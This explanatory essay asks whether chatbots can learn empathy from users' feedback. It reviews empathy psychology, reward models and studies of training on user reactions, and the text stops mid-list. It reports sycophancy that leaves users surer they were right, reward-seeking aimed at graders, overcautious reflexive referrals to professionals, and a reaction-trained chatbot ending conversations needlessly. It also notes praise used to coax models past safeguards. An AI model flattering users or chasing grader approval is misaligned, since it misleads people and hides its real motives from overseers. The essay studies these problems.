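# Can AI Systems Learn Empathy and Tenderness from the People They Talk To?

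## What it would mean to learn empathy

Researchers who study empathy in artificial intelligence investigate whether a program can work out how a person feels and respond in a way that serves that person. Most current work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by estimating which words are likely to come next. These models already sound empathic to many people. *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which raters found a model's replies more empathic than human ones. Conversations also contain signs of how a person took the last reply, and developers can train models on those signs. Whether a model could learn empathy this way depends on what "empathy" and "learn" mean, and both words have several meanings.

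Suppose a user tells a chatbot late in the evening that his manager criticised him in front of the whole team, and asks what he should do. The model replies with a list: write down what happened, ask for a private meeting, look up the complaints procedure. The user answers "fine, whatever". His answer is a user signal, which is anything in a conversation that carries information about how the user took the last reply, whether or not he meant it as feedback. But this signal gives the model little information. He may be accepting the advice and going to bed. He may be annoyed because he wanted somebody to agree that the manager behaved badly and got a procedure instead. He may feel worse than before and be giving up on help, or he may type like that to everyone. The model still has to reply, and a reply that is good in one of these cases would be poor in another.

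### Knowing, feeling and caring

Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels and why, such as what someone feels when they say "fine, whatever". Affective empathy is feeling something that matches what the other person feels, as when a listener feels a pang of humiliation at someone else's humiliation. Empathic concern is being moved to help another person for that person's own sake. Tenderness is gentle, protective warmth towards someone seen as vulnerable.

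Everyday speech and much research use "empathy" for several different things. In *These Things Called Empathy* (2011, first published in 2009), the social psychologist C. Daniel Batson counted eight states that researchers call empathy. He traced the confusion to the use of one word to answer two questions: how a person can know what another is thinking and feeling, and what leads a person to respond with care to another's suffering. His example is a friend who cries over lunch because she has just lost her job. Knowing that she is hurt and scared is one of the eight states. Five more are possible routes to that knowledge: copying her posture or matching her neural activity, coming to feel what she feels, projecting oneself into her situation, imagining how she feels, and imagining how one would feel in her place. The remaining two are reactions to the knowledge: feeling distress at the sight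 of her distress, and feeling for her.

Batson treats these as separate states, any of which can occur without the others. Zaki (2016), in *Empathy*, prefers to treat empathy as one construct with several related components. A program that reads feelings accurately would have part of empathy on Zaki's view, but on Batson's it would have one of several things people call empathy, which would not imply that it had any of the others. Batson's division is safer here because the skill of reading people and the wish to help them do not always occur together in humans. In a discussion below his essay, Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, mentions chess players and negotiators who take an opponent's perspective in order to thwart him. A chatbot could likewise understand exactly what the man meant by "fine, whatever" and use that to keep him subscribed.

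Feeling what another person feels is also different from feeling for him. Malbois (2022), in *What is Sympathy?*, calls the second sympathy and describes it as emotional experience focused on another person. As Batson points out, one can feel for an unconscious accident victim who feels nothing. Matching feelings can even get in the way of feeling for others. A nervous passenger on a rough flight who focuses on his own nerves is likely to feel less for the other passengers. On Batson's account, feeling for someone requires a belief about how that person is faring. The belief need not be true, but help based on a false one is likely to go wrong. A listener who cared deeply about the man but mistook his "fine, whatever" for contentment would leave him alone at the wrong moment.

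If Batson is right, a model's lack of matching feelings would not by itself rule out concern. But the model would still need an emotion of some kind, since Batson's empathic concern is itself an emotion, which he says produces a motive to help. The emotion and the motive usually occur together in people but might not in a program, so the evidence for each needs to be considered separately.

### Tenderness and sympathy

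There is a small literature on tenderness. Batson and three colleagues asked undergraduate women at the University of Kansas to read an article about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a 20-year-old student, a three-year-old child, a five-year-old dog or a four-month-old puppy. The readers rated the student as most like themselves, but Batson reports that they felt the least concern for her. On a scale from 1 to 7, their concern was 4.25 for the student, 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy. He concludes that tender feeling for strangers grows out of parental care, which humans extend well beyond their own children, and does not depend on seeing oneself in the other. The results support his claim about similarity better than his claim about parental care, since the readers felt more concern for the grown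 dog than for the puppy.

Lishner, Batson and Huss proposed in *Tenderness and sympathy* (2011) that empathic concern includes two distinct emotions, tenderness evoked by vulnerability and sympathy evoked by current need. They tested this in two experiments. Participants felt tenderness toward vulnerable targets, even those with no current need, but not toward targets who weren't vulnerable. They felt little sympathy unless there was evidence of a current need.

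*Sympathy and Tenderness as Components of Dispositional Empathic Concern* (López-Pérez, Carrera and colleagues, 2017) links sympathy to current need and tenderness to vulnerability. A current need is a gap in someone's well-being now, such as pain, danger or illness. Vulnerability means being prone to such gaps later and seeming weak or defenceless. A child playing happily in a park, for example, needs nothing but still evokes tenderness. The paper also links sympathy with giving what a person needs at a particular moment, and tenderness with watching over someone for a period of time. The two feelings often occur together, because a person who is hurt is also temporarily weak. When 104 Spanish adults completed the researchers' questionnaire, a statistical model that separated the two dispositions fitted the answers well, and one that merged them fitted badly. The dispositions still correlated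 modestly, at 0.32.

The man with the unpleasant manager has a current need, and sympathy suits it, but nothing so far suggests that he is especially vulnerable. If he had mentioned that he was seventeen and in his first job, or that he had not slept for a week, tenderness would have been appropriate, and a fitting reply would have gone more slowly and paid more attention to how he was likely to be the next day. A model that spoke tenderly to every user would miss this distinction, and a grown man with an ordinary grievance might well find it patronising.

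### Three standards

A claim that a model has meaningfully learned empathy can mean at least three things.

By the standard of adjustment, a model's next message should depend on whether the man is content, annoyed or increasingly unhappy, and should change again if his state does. Suh and colleagues use a similar definition. They set aside whether the system has any inner feeling and list seven things that a user can observe, including whether it understood the user's emotions and point of view, responded appropriately, and remembered what the user had said earlier. They then had 109 information workers rate 695 of their own conversations with language models, scoring individual replies as well as whole conversations. Ratings differed a great deal from person to person, and even one poor reply substantially lowered the rating of the conversation. A language model predicted the users' ratings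 on a five-level scale correctly 48.7 per cent of the time, so much of what made a reply suitable was evidently hard to infer from the transcript.

This standard is demanding, and for some purposes it may be enough. Batson notes that helping professions such as medicine and counselling often emphasize accurate knowledge of the client's state, partly because strong emotion can interfere with effective help. But a user's rating of how empathic a reply seemed also partly reflects how much they liked it, so a reply can adjust to their state in a way they rate highly and still do them no good.

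The standard of concern therefore requires caring about a person's good even when what would please them would not benefit them. Suppose the man next asks for help writing a stinging resignation letter to send to the entire company tonight. Writing it would please him, but a friend would probably suggest waiting until morning and then leave the choice to him. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has put a similar aim in writing. *Claude's Constitution* ties helpfulness to care for people's "deep interests and intentions" and distinguishes it from "pleasing the user". Amanda Askell, the document's primary author, said that telling people something hard to hear is "a way of exemplifying care for the person", as Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports. She also said that people like others to look out for them without being paternalistic, and the constitution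 asks Claude to treat users as adults who can judge what is good for them. These statements describe an intention, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

By the standard of feeling, a model has empathy only if it feels something itself when it meets the man's distress. Some people will accept nothing less. The primatologist Frans de Waal, replying to Batson's essay, held that nobody would speak of empathy where the emotional component was missing, however advanced the understanding. Suh and colleagues treat whether the model feels anything as irrelevant to their measure.

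Meeting one of these standards is weak evidence of meeting another. People who feel another person's distress strongly sometimes avoid it, and a system that felt nothing might still reliably prioritize someone's good.

### Three senses of "learn"

A model can adapt within one conversation. Its input for each reply includes everything the man has typed so far, so after "fine, whatever" it may drop the lists and write more briefly for the rest of the evening. This adaptation is lost when the conversation ends.

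Some chatbots can also save notes about a user. For example, the software might record that a man dislikes lists when he is upset, then add that note to the model's input the next time he starts a conversation. The model itself doesn't change, and other users notice no difference.

Training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The change lasts and affects everyone who uses the model afterwards, including people who mean something quite different by "fine, whatever". The stronger claims about learning empathy concern this kind of change.

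The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer has the model predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, adjusting its weights to improve the predictions. That writing includes many people consoling one another, so the resulting "base model" can already continue a sad message with a kind one, though it can also continue it with a cruel one. Post-training then refines the base model for a purpose. One method is supervised fine-tuning, further training on selected examples, such as conversations in which a skilled listener handled a curt message well. This makes the model more likely to give similar answers.

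In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of copying an example, and a grader gives each one a number, the reward, which training tries to raise. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. When the rewards reflect what people prefer, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model can be treated as a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible replies. Suppose that after "fine, whatever" the policy gives another list a probability of 60 per cent, a gentle question 30 per cent and a brief goodnight 10 per cent. If the grader keeps scoring the gentle question highest, training raises its probability. The reward applies to the words of the reply and carries no information about why the policy favoured them.

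That gap can affect more than a single reply. Anthropic gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even in unusual cases where this does not serve the person. Anthropic worries that the model would also learn that it is the sort of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. The example is a reason to ask about the motive behind a rewarded reply, though the constitution presents it as Anthropic's present understanding of how training generalises and reports no experiment on it.

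### Four descriptions of one kind reply

Suppose that after training, the model tells the man that the list probably missed the point, and asks whether he would like to talk about what happened or leave it for tonight. This is a good reply, and at least four descriptions of the model could explain it.

Learning empathy could mean surface imitation, or reproducing the wording of empathy without adjusting to what the person needs. Soft apologies follow curt replies in countless written conversations, so a model that apologizes to a curt user may only be producing the usual continuation, and would do the same if the user were content. Warm wording can easily be added without adding help. *Who Cares?*, by Branch and Covaci, compares how two assistants on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one instructed to be warm and the other to be neutral in tone, answered the same messages. When a user wrote about an application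 that had failed for unclear reasons, both assistants asked to see the notice and offered to find the stated reason and the next step, but only the warm one said it was sorry. When a user in acute distress asked for company, both pointed to urgent human help, but the warm one also offered to stay. Branch and Covaci read this offer as an implicit promise that the system could not keep past the end of the session. They wrote the scenes themselves and did not test them on users, so the comparison doesn't show how people would respond.

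Another explanation is approval-tracking, in which the model does what pleases the user now, whether or not it helps, without considering a grader. An annoyed man tends to soften when someone admits missing the point, and training has made the model good at getting that reaction. The same habit can become sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of the truth or the user's good.

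Reward-seeking means letting behaviour depend on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Here the model would ask its gentle question because it believes graders favour gentle questions, and the man's mood would matter only as a clue to the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader or the oversight process and lets beliefs about it guide its behaviour. A model may repeatedly earn high reward without any notion of reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues also think that how reward-seeking a model is can vary with the setting. The same model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders when it works on long tasks that resemble its training.

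The remaining description is that the model is concerned for the man's good. It asks because he may be hurt, and because a question he can decline lets him either talk or go to bed.

The reply is identical under all four. More training on exchanges like this one would not separate them. As Højmark and colleagues explain, a model that pursues the grader's judgment and a model that pursues the intended goal behave alike wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so training penalises neither. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues more generally that different motivations can all produce the behaviour that training selects, yet lead to very different behaviour once the model is in use. One possibility in the post is a "kludge", a bundle of aims that happened to score well in training, such as saying sycophantic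 things to the user. A real chatbot might be such a mixture, partly imitating, partly pleasing, and in some situations doing what is good for the person.

Calling any of these a motivation need not imply much about the model's internal workings. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model*, the earlier piece that the post clarifies, treats a motivation as a description of which outputs follow from which inputs. Such a description is useful because it helps predict what the system will do, and the piece makes no claim that anything like a motive exists inside. In that sense, saying that the model is concerned for the man's good means predicting that it will choose the replies it expects to do him good, even on evenings when he would rather hear something else. That prediction can be true or false whether or not the model feels anything.

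## What tone, pacing and trust reveal about a person

A model needs some evidence of how the man is doing to choose replies that help him. In a typed chat, that evidence is his words and perhaps a rating. A spoken chat may add his tone of voice and the timing of his answers. Over several weeks, a developer can also see how much he tells the chatbot and whether he keeps coming back. All these signals carry some information, but several different states of mind can produce the same signal, and sometimes a signal improves while the person does worse.

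### What people type

Asking users to rate replies interrupts them, so some researchers look for feedback in the messages users already write. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) does this with two large collections of real conversations. WildChat holds conversations with GPT models that people could use for free in exchange for sharing their logs. LMSYS comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models, so many of its users were testing the models rather than seeking help.

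Liu and colleagues took 109 of these conversations and labelled every user message after the opening one. They borrowed their categories of feedback from earlier work by Don-Yehiya and colleagues:

- praise, such as "Great job!"
- rephrasing the request to get a better answer
- telling the model that it was wrong
- telling the model that it was wrong and how to correct the mistake
- asking for information that the reply left out

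Feedback was very common by this count. In WildChat, it appeared in 30 of the 34 second messages and 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, it appeared in 43 of 74 and 24 of 25. Praise was rare, and later messages often contained negative feedback. The LMSYS figures may be somewhat high, because those conversations came from a data set whose annotators had searched for feedback. Satisfied users may also leave early, in which case the people still typing at the fifth message are mostly those who haven't yet got what they wanted. It is also hard to tell why a user stops typing, since he may have what he needs or may have given up.

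These categories mainly record whether a reply met the user's request. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the model to label the y-axis of a plot, which shows that the reply was incomplete but reveals very little about the user's mood. A rephrased question can mean that the model misread a clear request, that the user worded it badly, or that he has changed his mind. "Fine, whatever" has no obvious place on the list, and one annotator might call it a complaint while another might see no feedback in it. Liu and colleagues checked their own consistency on about half of the conversations, using a measure on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.74 when separating only positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 with the full set of categories.

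GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did much worse at the task. Liu and colleagues gave it whole conversations, with instructions and worked examples. It identified only 35.9 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1 per cent of the messages it flagged did contain some. A newer model might well do better, but it would still be scored against labels on which careful human readers partly disagree.

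Praise also has more than one meaning. Liu and colleagues used an automatic toxicity score to compare requests that led to praise with randomly chosen ones, and those that led to praise were slightly more toxic in both collections, LMSYS and WildChat. When they read examples, they found that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent, and the compliments served to encourage the model. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written, so the thanks there may often have been sincere. The paper doesn't count how often praise was insincere, but a model that learned to seek compliments from everyone would be learning partly from people who were coaxing it to comply with improper requests.

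Liu and colleagues also tried to improve two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, with this feedback. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes only the original request, then trained the small models on the rewrites. With WildChat data, using the complaint raised Vicuna's score from 6.38 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions. But it lowered Vicuna's score on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests, from 27.97 to 23.38, below the 26.0 it had before any training. Training the models to favour praised replies over criticised ones also lowered Vicuna's WildBench score, though it helped Mistral.

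One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If so, the same could happen with feelings. A model that has learned to look for hurt behind short messages might keep looking for it even when a user has said plainly that he only wants the complaints procedure.

### What people report

Ratings avoid some of this guesswork because the user states a judgement. After each conversation, participants in the study by Suh and colleagues rated the model's replies from "very poor" to "very good", or marked empathy as irrelevant. They considered empathy relevant to 45.9 per cent of 6,997 turns. Because the ratings came afterwards, they may partly reflect how the conversation turned out.

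Some of what shaped the ratings never appeared in the conversation. One participant marked the model down for not offering videos, but had never asked for any. Another gave about as clear a signal as typed text allows, and told the model that a list of seven suggestions was "kind of overwhelming". The model apologised for overwhelming the user and then sent three more suggestions. The participant rated this reply poor and called its empathy superficial.

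People also used the scale differently. In Suh and colleagues' analysis, the model used, the topic, the participant's traits and mood, and whether the conversation contained a poor reply together explained about 29 per cent of the variation in overall empathy ratings. Allowing each participant a personal baseline raised the figure to about 50 per cent, so the ratings depended a good deal on who gave them. Participants who said they trusted AI gave higher ratings, while those most interested in using AI every day gave lower ones. Conversations with at least one poor reply scored about two-thirds of a point lower on the five-point scale, other things being equal. A middling rating could therefore mean that a strict rater was satisfied or that a generous one was disappointed.

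GPT-4o predicted these ratings less well than its accuracy of 48.7 per cent suggests, because always answering "very good" would have been right 47 per cent of the time. It came within one level of the user's rating in 96 per cent of cases, but always answering "good" would have done so in 97 per cent. Its predictions did contain some information, as they correlated with the users' ratings at 0.369, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match in ranking. However, users rated only 20 of the 672 conversations in this test poor or very poor, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can notice that a conversation is going badly.

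Developers can also measure how long people talk. In the same study, conversations with a poor reply averaged 11.7 turns, against 9.5 for the rest, and users wrote longer messages in them. This may be partly because a longer conversation offers more chances for a poor reply. But people also have to keep explaining themselves when a model misunderstands them. One participant needed four rounds of feedback to get a usable training plan for a backpacking trip, and a developer who took length as a sign of interest would count that conversation as a success.

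### What a voice adds

People can change the meaning of a sentence by the way they speak it. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), a test of empathy in models that handle audio, describes prosody as variation in pitch, loudness, timbre, speech rate and pauses. Prosody can turn a compliment into sarcasm or reveal a feeling that a transcript leaves out. If the man laughs as he says "fine, whatever", he may be joking about taking advice from a machine, but if he says the same words slowly and flatly, he may have given up on the conversation.

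Many voice assistants work from such a transcript. A speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud, so the language model never receives the user's tone. *Sympatheia* (2026), a paper on a voice assistant that adapts to emotion, describes how recent systems have moved towards taking in and producing speech more directly. This preserves timing and other vocal cues, though a model that receives them may still fail to use them.

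Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EchoMind* by keeping the words the same and changing the voice. They wrote 1,137 short scripts whose wording did not reveal the speaker's state, and produced most of them in three vocal styles. The cues included six emotions, shouting, whispering, fast and slow speech, sobbing, sighs, yawns, the speaker's age and background sounds. Twelve speech models from 2024 and 2025 answered multiple-choice questions about the voice, then questions that required combining the voice with the words, and finally replied to the speaker.

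The models recognised words well, with the strongest getting about 3 per cent of them wrong, but they were much worse at recognising how the words were spoken. GPT-4o-Audio did best, correctly answering 66 per cent of the questions about the voice and 68 per cent of those that combined voice and words, while the weakest models scored around 25 per cent on both. GPT-4o also graded the replies on a five-point scale. Six models averaged above 4 for fitting the conversation, but none did for using cues from the speaker's voice, so a reply can evidently seem quite suitable even when the model has missed the tone.

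It is less clear whether the models failed to detect the cue or failed to act on it. *TASTE2* (2026), a paper on speech models, cites the benchmark as evidence that a model can detect a vocal cue without adapting its reply. Another result from Zhou and colleagues suggests that failure to detect the cue was a large part of the problem. When they told three models in words which cue the recording contained, GPT-4o-Audio's score for using it rose from 3.42 to 4.45. But naming the cue also draws attention to it, so the model may have partly detected it before without using it.

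The models may perform worse in ordinary use. They had more trouble with recordings by two people with voice-acting skills than with synthetic speech, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of human voices. An actor performing sadness also wants the listener to notice it, while someone in an ordinary conversation may be trying not to sound upset.

Even if a model heard perfectly, a voice would still be ambiguous, as typed messages are. A slow, quiet voice can come from sadness, tiredness, a sore throat or a child asleep in the next room, and some people always talk that way. Someone who shouts may be angry, delighted or somewhere noisy, such as a railway platform. Knowing how a person usually sounds would sometimes help, because a change from their normal voice is probably more informative than the voice itself.

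Researchers have also begun to train models on tone. *ParaS2S* (2025) used reinforcement learning to reward spoken replies that suited the user's speech in both content and style. The researchers found that existing audio models were unreliable graders because they often inferred vocal cues from the words and reported them as present in the recording. Such a grader might report that a cheerful voice describing a funeral sounded sad. The researchers therefore developed a training method to tie the grader's judgements to the voice itself. Their finding also suggests that giving any speech model recordings where the voice and the words disagree could test whether it uses the voice.

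People and automatic graders can also disagree about how warm a reply is. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored GPT-4o-Audio at 3.34 out of 5 for matching the speaker's vocal style and emotional state, while human listeners, who found its voice rather formal, gave it 2.49. Gemini scored a rival model, Step-Audio, lower than the listeners did, at 3.35 compared with 4.15. A developer who trained on Gemini's scores would have seen almost no difference between two voices that people rated very differently.

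### Pauses and interruptions

Pacing includes how fast someone talks, response delay, interruptions and turn-taking. Response delay is the time between one speaker finishing and the next starting. An interruption occurs when someone starts talking before the other person has finished. Turn-taking is how two speakers manage the change from one to the other, including the small signs they use to show that they have finished or want to go on.

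A four-second delay before "fine, whatever" could mean that the man felt hurt. He could also have been thinking about the advice, reading another message or dealing with a bad connection. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, because people cut in when they are impatient, enthusiastic or agree so strongly that they finish the other person's sentence. The assistant may also have caused the overlap by mistaking a pause for the end of the user's sentence, so that he seems to interrupt when he is only trying to finish it.

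To respond well to these cues, a system has to listen while it is speaking, which is known as full-duplex conversation. *Sympatheia* lists several recent models designed for real-time speech, such as Moshi and Qwen3-Omni, but notes that empathy was not a main objective in their design. *TASTE2* works towards full-duplex conversation but leaves adapting to a user's unprompted vocal cues for later. The EchoMind benchmark includes speech rate, but each item is a single remark followed by a single reply, so its results don't show whether a model can interpret a hesitation or an interruption, even if the model recognises tone well.

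A typed chat loses nearly all of this. Unless the developer adds the time of each message to the model's input, a reply sent after three seconds looks the same as one sent after an hour. The model also cannot see text the user deleted before sending.

### Trust

Researchers measure trust in a chatbot in at least four ways: stated trust (what people report on a questionnaire), disclosure (how much they reveal about themselves), reliance (how far they act on what the chatbot tells them) and return visits (how often they come back). One of these can rise while another falls, so trust is an uncertain guide to how well a chatbot treats someone, even though it builds up over time.

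In their survey, Suh and colleagues asked participants separately whether they trusted AI and whether they would disclose personal information to it. Those who trusted AI more gave higher empathy ratings, but willingness to disclose made no detectable difference to the ratings. People who said they were willing to disclose were even slightly less likely to bring the chatbot a personal problem. That result is only suggestive, because the researchers encouraged everyone to vary their topics and a work problem can also be very private. People may also confide in a chatbot because they have no one else to tell, or because nobody they know will find out, neither of which requires much trust in its advice.

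The largest study here on trust and flattery is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that these posters were in the wrong, but the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

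Three experiments with 2,405 participants then examined how such support affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

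After the live chat, people who had talked to the supportive version were about 25 per cent more convinced that they had been right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Yet participants preferred the supportive replies. In the live chat, they rated the quality of these replies 9 per cent higher and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the model again for similar questions.

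Their trust rose as well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, list the questionnaire's items. Four concern performance, such as whether the model is capable and dependable, and six concern morality, such as whether it is truthful, considerate and genuine. In the live chat, the supportive version scored 8 per cent higher on performance and 9 per cent higher on morality. A developer reading only these scores would conclude that the supportive version was more considerate.

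So people can trust an AI more when it serves them worse, at least where agreeing with them is bad advice. The imagined disputes are the best evidence for this because a large group of outsiders had judged the user to be at fault, though a Reddit community has its own norms and biases. In the live chats, nobody had established who was right, and some participants may have deserved the support. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral adviser, so part of the difference in trust could reflect dislike of a model that condemned everything the user had done. A friend who listened to the whole story and then disagreed with one part of it might have earned more trust than either version.

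Reliance is harder to measure than trust because researchers have to find out what people do afterwards. Cheng and colleagues mostly asked about intentions, but they also had participants write to the other person in the conflict. In these letters, 75 per cent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received support. The replies clearly influenced what people wrote, although nobody sent the letters as part of the experiment.

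This study also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did. So did the one by Suh and colleagues, where people who found the chatbot more empathic were more willing to use it again for the same task. Actual visits would be stronger evidence of behaviour but no easier to interpret, because a visit log wouldn't show why someone came back. The man might return every evening because the conversations help him deal with his manager, or because nothing has changed at work and complaining to a sympathetic chatbot is easier than asking for a meeting.

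### The effect of knowing that an AI wrote it

People can also react differently to the same words depending on who they think wrote them. In one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 participants read replies written by an AI, but the researchers told some of them that the reply came from another person. On scales of about seven points, the human label raised moral trust by 1.09, trust in performance by 0.56 and the rated quality of the reply by 0.64. It also made people more willing to return for advice.

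The label had no significant effect on how far the replies swayed people. Supportive replies made participants surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, whether or not they believed an AI had written them. Here too, participants said they trusted the AI less but were not influenced less, so a user's scepticism about a chatbot is weak evidence that he will discount what it tells him.

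*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments that found a similar effect on feeling heard. People prefer AI replies to human ones when they do not know who wrote them. Once they learn that a message came from an AI, most report feeling significantly less heard and supported.

A low rating from a chatbot user could therefore mean that the reply didn't fit how he felt, or that it did but he didn't want to hear it from a machine. Changing the wording might help in the first case but would probably do little in the second. The label also makes it risky to compare studies. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues knew they were rating an AI, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of raters who judged unlabelled messages.

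## How a user's reply can change the model

The man's answer to the list of advice can change the model's next reply, but it changes the weights only if a developer saves the conversation, turns his message into a training signal and runs an update. Training methods differ mainly in how much of the message they use.

### Labelling a reply good or bad

The simplest method labels each reply by what the user wrote next. If the man says thanks, the reply is labeled good and training makes it more likely, and if he complains, it is labeled bad and training makes it less likely. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) adds a neutral label and uses everything the user said afterwards. The researchers repeated the process over several rounds, adding new conversations each time.

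A label preserves very little of the information in a message. If the man complains about a list and training lowers its probability from 60 per cent to 50, the probability of other replies must rise by ten points in total, but the label doesn't indicate whether he wanted a gentle question or a brief goodnight.

The rule for choosing labels also affects how the chatbot behaves. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules using 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot. One rule counted a reply as good if the user wrote anything back. Another counted it as good only if the user's next message had at least five words and an emotion classifier detected joy in it. The researchers trained a separate classifier to predict each label, leaving BlenderBot's weights unchanged. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate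 replies, and the software used the one with the highest score.

Selecting for any user response raised the share of controversial chatbot replies from 17 to 24.5 per cent and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 per cent, possibly because provoking people keeps them talking. Selecting for joyful responses lowered the shares to 8.5 and 6 per cent, but Pang and colleagues warn that avoiding controversial messages could also prevent discussion of serious matters, including unfortunate everyday situations. Someone whose manager has just humiliated him is unlikely to write a joyful message, however well the chatbot listens, so a chatbot selected for joy might do best by changing the subject.

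### Reward models from real conversations

A reward model is a model trained to score replies, so that it can act as the grader. It can score replies that no user has reacted to, so a developer can train on far more examples than the original conversations contain.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, built a reward model from WildChat. A language model sorted users' follow-up messages into five levels: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. It labeled a message neutral unless there was strong evidence for another level. The researchers then discarded the neutral messages, except for about 12,000 that closely resembled a nearby message with positive feedback. They would probably have discarded a message like "Fine, whatever". About 186,000 replies remained, scored from 1 for rejection to 4 for satisfaction.

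For a new reply, the reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the reward is 2.6.

Peng and colleagues used these rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best and the worst. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the best reply more probable relative to the worst. The model's average score rose from 58.1 to 62.6 on six benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and open-ended writing.

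A small number of wrong labels can greatly distort what a reward model prefers. Users often complained when a model rightly refused an improper request, so Peng and colleagues had a language model look for unjustified complaints, and corrected about 572 labels. The reward model preferred a proper refusal in 90.4 per cent of test cases with this correction, compared with 28.5 per cent without it.

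The same problem can arise whenever a good reply is unwelcome. Suppose the model suggests that the man wait until morning before sending his resignation letter to the whole company, and he answers angrily. The model's suggestion would probably get a low score, because the researchers corrected for complaints about refusals but had no similar check for honest advice. Positive labels can mislead too. Relevant follow-up questions counted as positive engagement, which makes sense for someone learning to program, but a man who spent two hours asking about the same humiliating meeting would also look satisfied.

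Meta has tested a reward of this kind on a live service. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), the reward model predicted whether a user would leave a "Love Reaction" on a message. The researchers randomly assigned users to an ordinary model or to one of two models trained to raise this prediction. The trained models received more Love Reactions, with the largest increases in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The more heavily trained of the two also began ending conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people react warmly to a goodbye. The experiment is good evidence that user reactions can change how a chatbot behaves in emotional conversations, but weaker evidence of empathy, because a Love Reaction shows that someone liked a message, not whether it helped them.

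### Using what the user asked for

A user's complaint often describes a better reply. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, presents two ways of using this. When a WildChat user was unhappy with a reply, the model rewrote it using the user's next message, and direct preference optimization (DPO) made the rewrite more probable than the original. For requests without such a message, the model wrote 64 candidate replies, and a reward model ranked them using a short summary of what that user had seemed to like in the past.

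Both methods worked well on the researchers' measures. After training on rewrites, and with the summary in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote replies that an OpenAI model judged better than the original ChatGPT replies in 54.9 per cent of comparisons, up from 32.5 per cent for the untrained model. Ten human participants preferred the rewrite-trained model to the untrained one 72.6 per cent of the time.

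However, most of the improvement depended on filtering the data. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a conventional reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without the filter, the gain on their main measure fell from about 23 points to 2.5. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar method. The filter also meant that a user's complaint could affect training only if the reward model scored the resulting rewrite at least as high as the original. If the reward model scored a thorough list above a sympathetic question, the filter would remove the rewrites the man needed.

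Users may also be a poor guide to comforting someone. A language model inferred from the histories of 5,000 WildChat users that 84.5 per cent preferred serious, formal and professional replies, while 4.9 per cent preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones. People who want help with code or essays have good reason to prefer the formal style, but a model trained on their feedback could also use it with someone who is upset. Data from more people generally helps. Jin and colleagues and Peng and colleagues both got better models from many users than from the same amount of data from few. But adding more people who want help with essays would not show a model how to comfort anyone.

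### Re-scoring a reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without labels, rewrites and a separate reward model. Their method relies on the fact that a model can often see what was wrong with its reply once it has read the user's response. It works on tokens, which are words or parts of words:

1. The model writes a reply, giving each token a certain probability.
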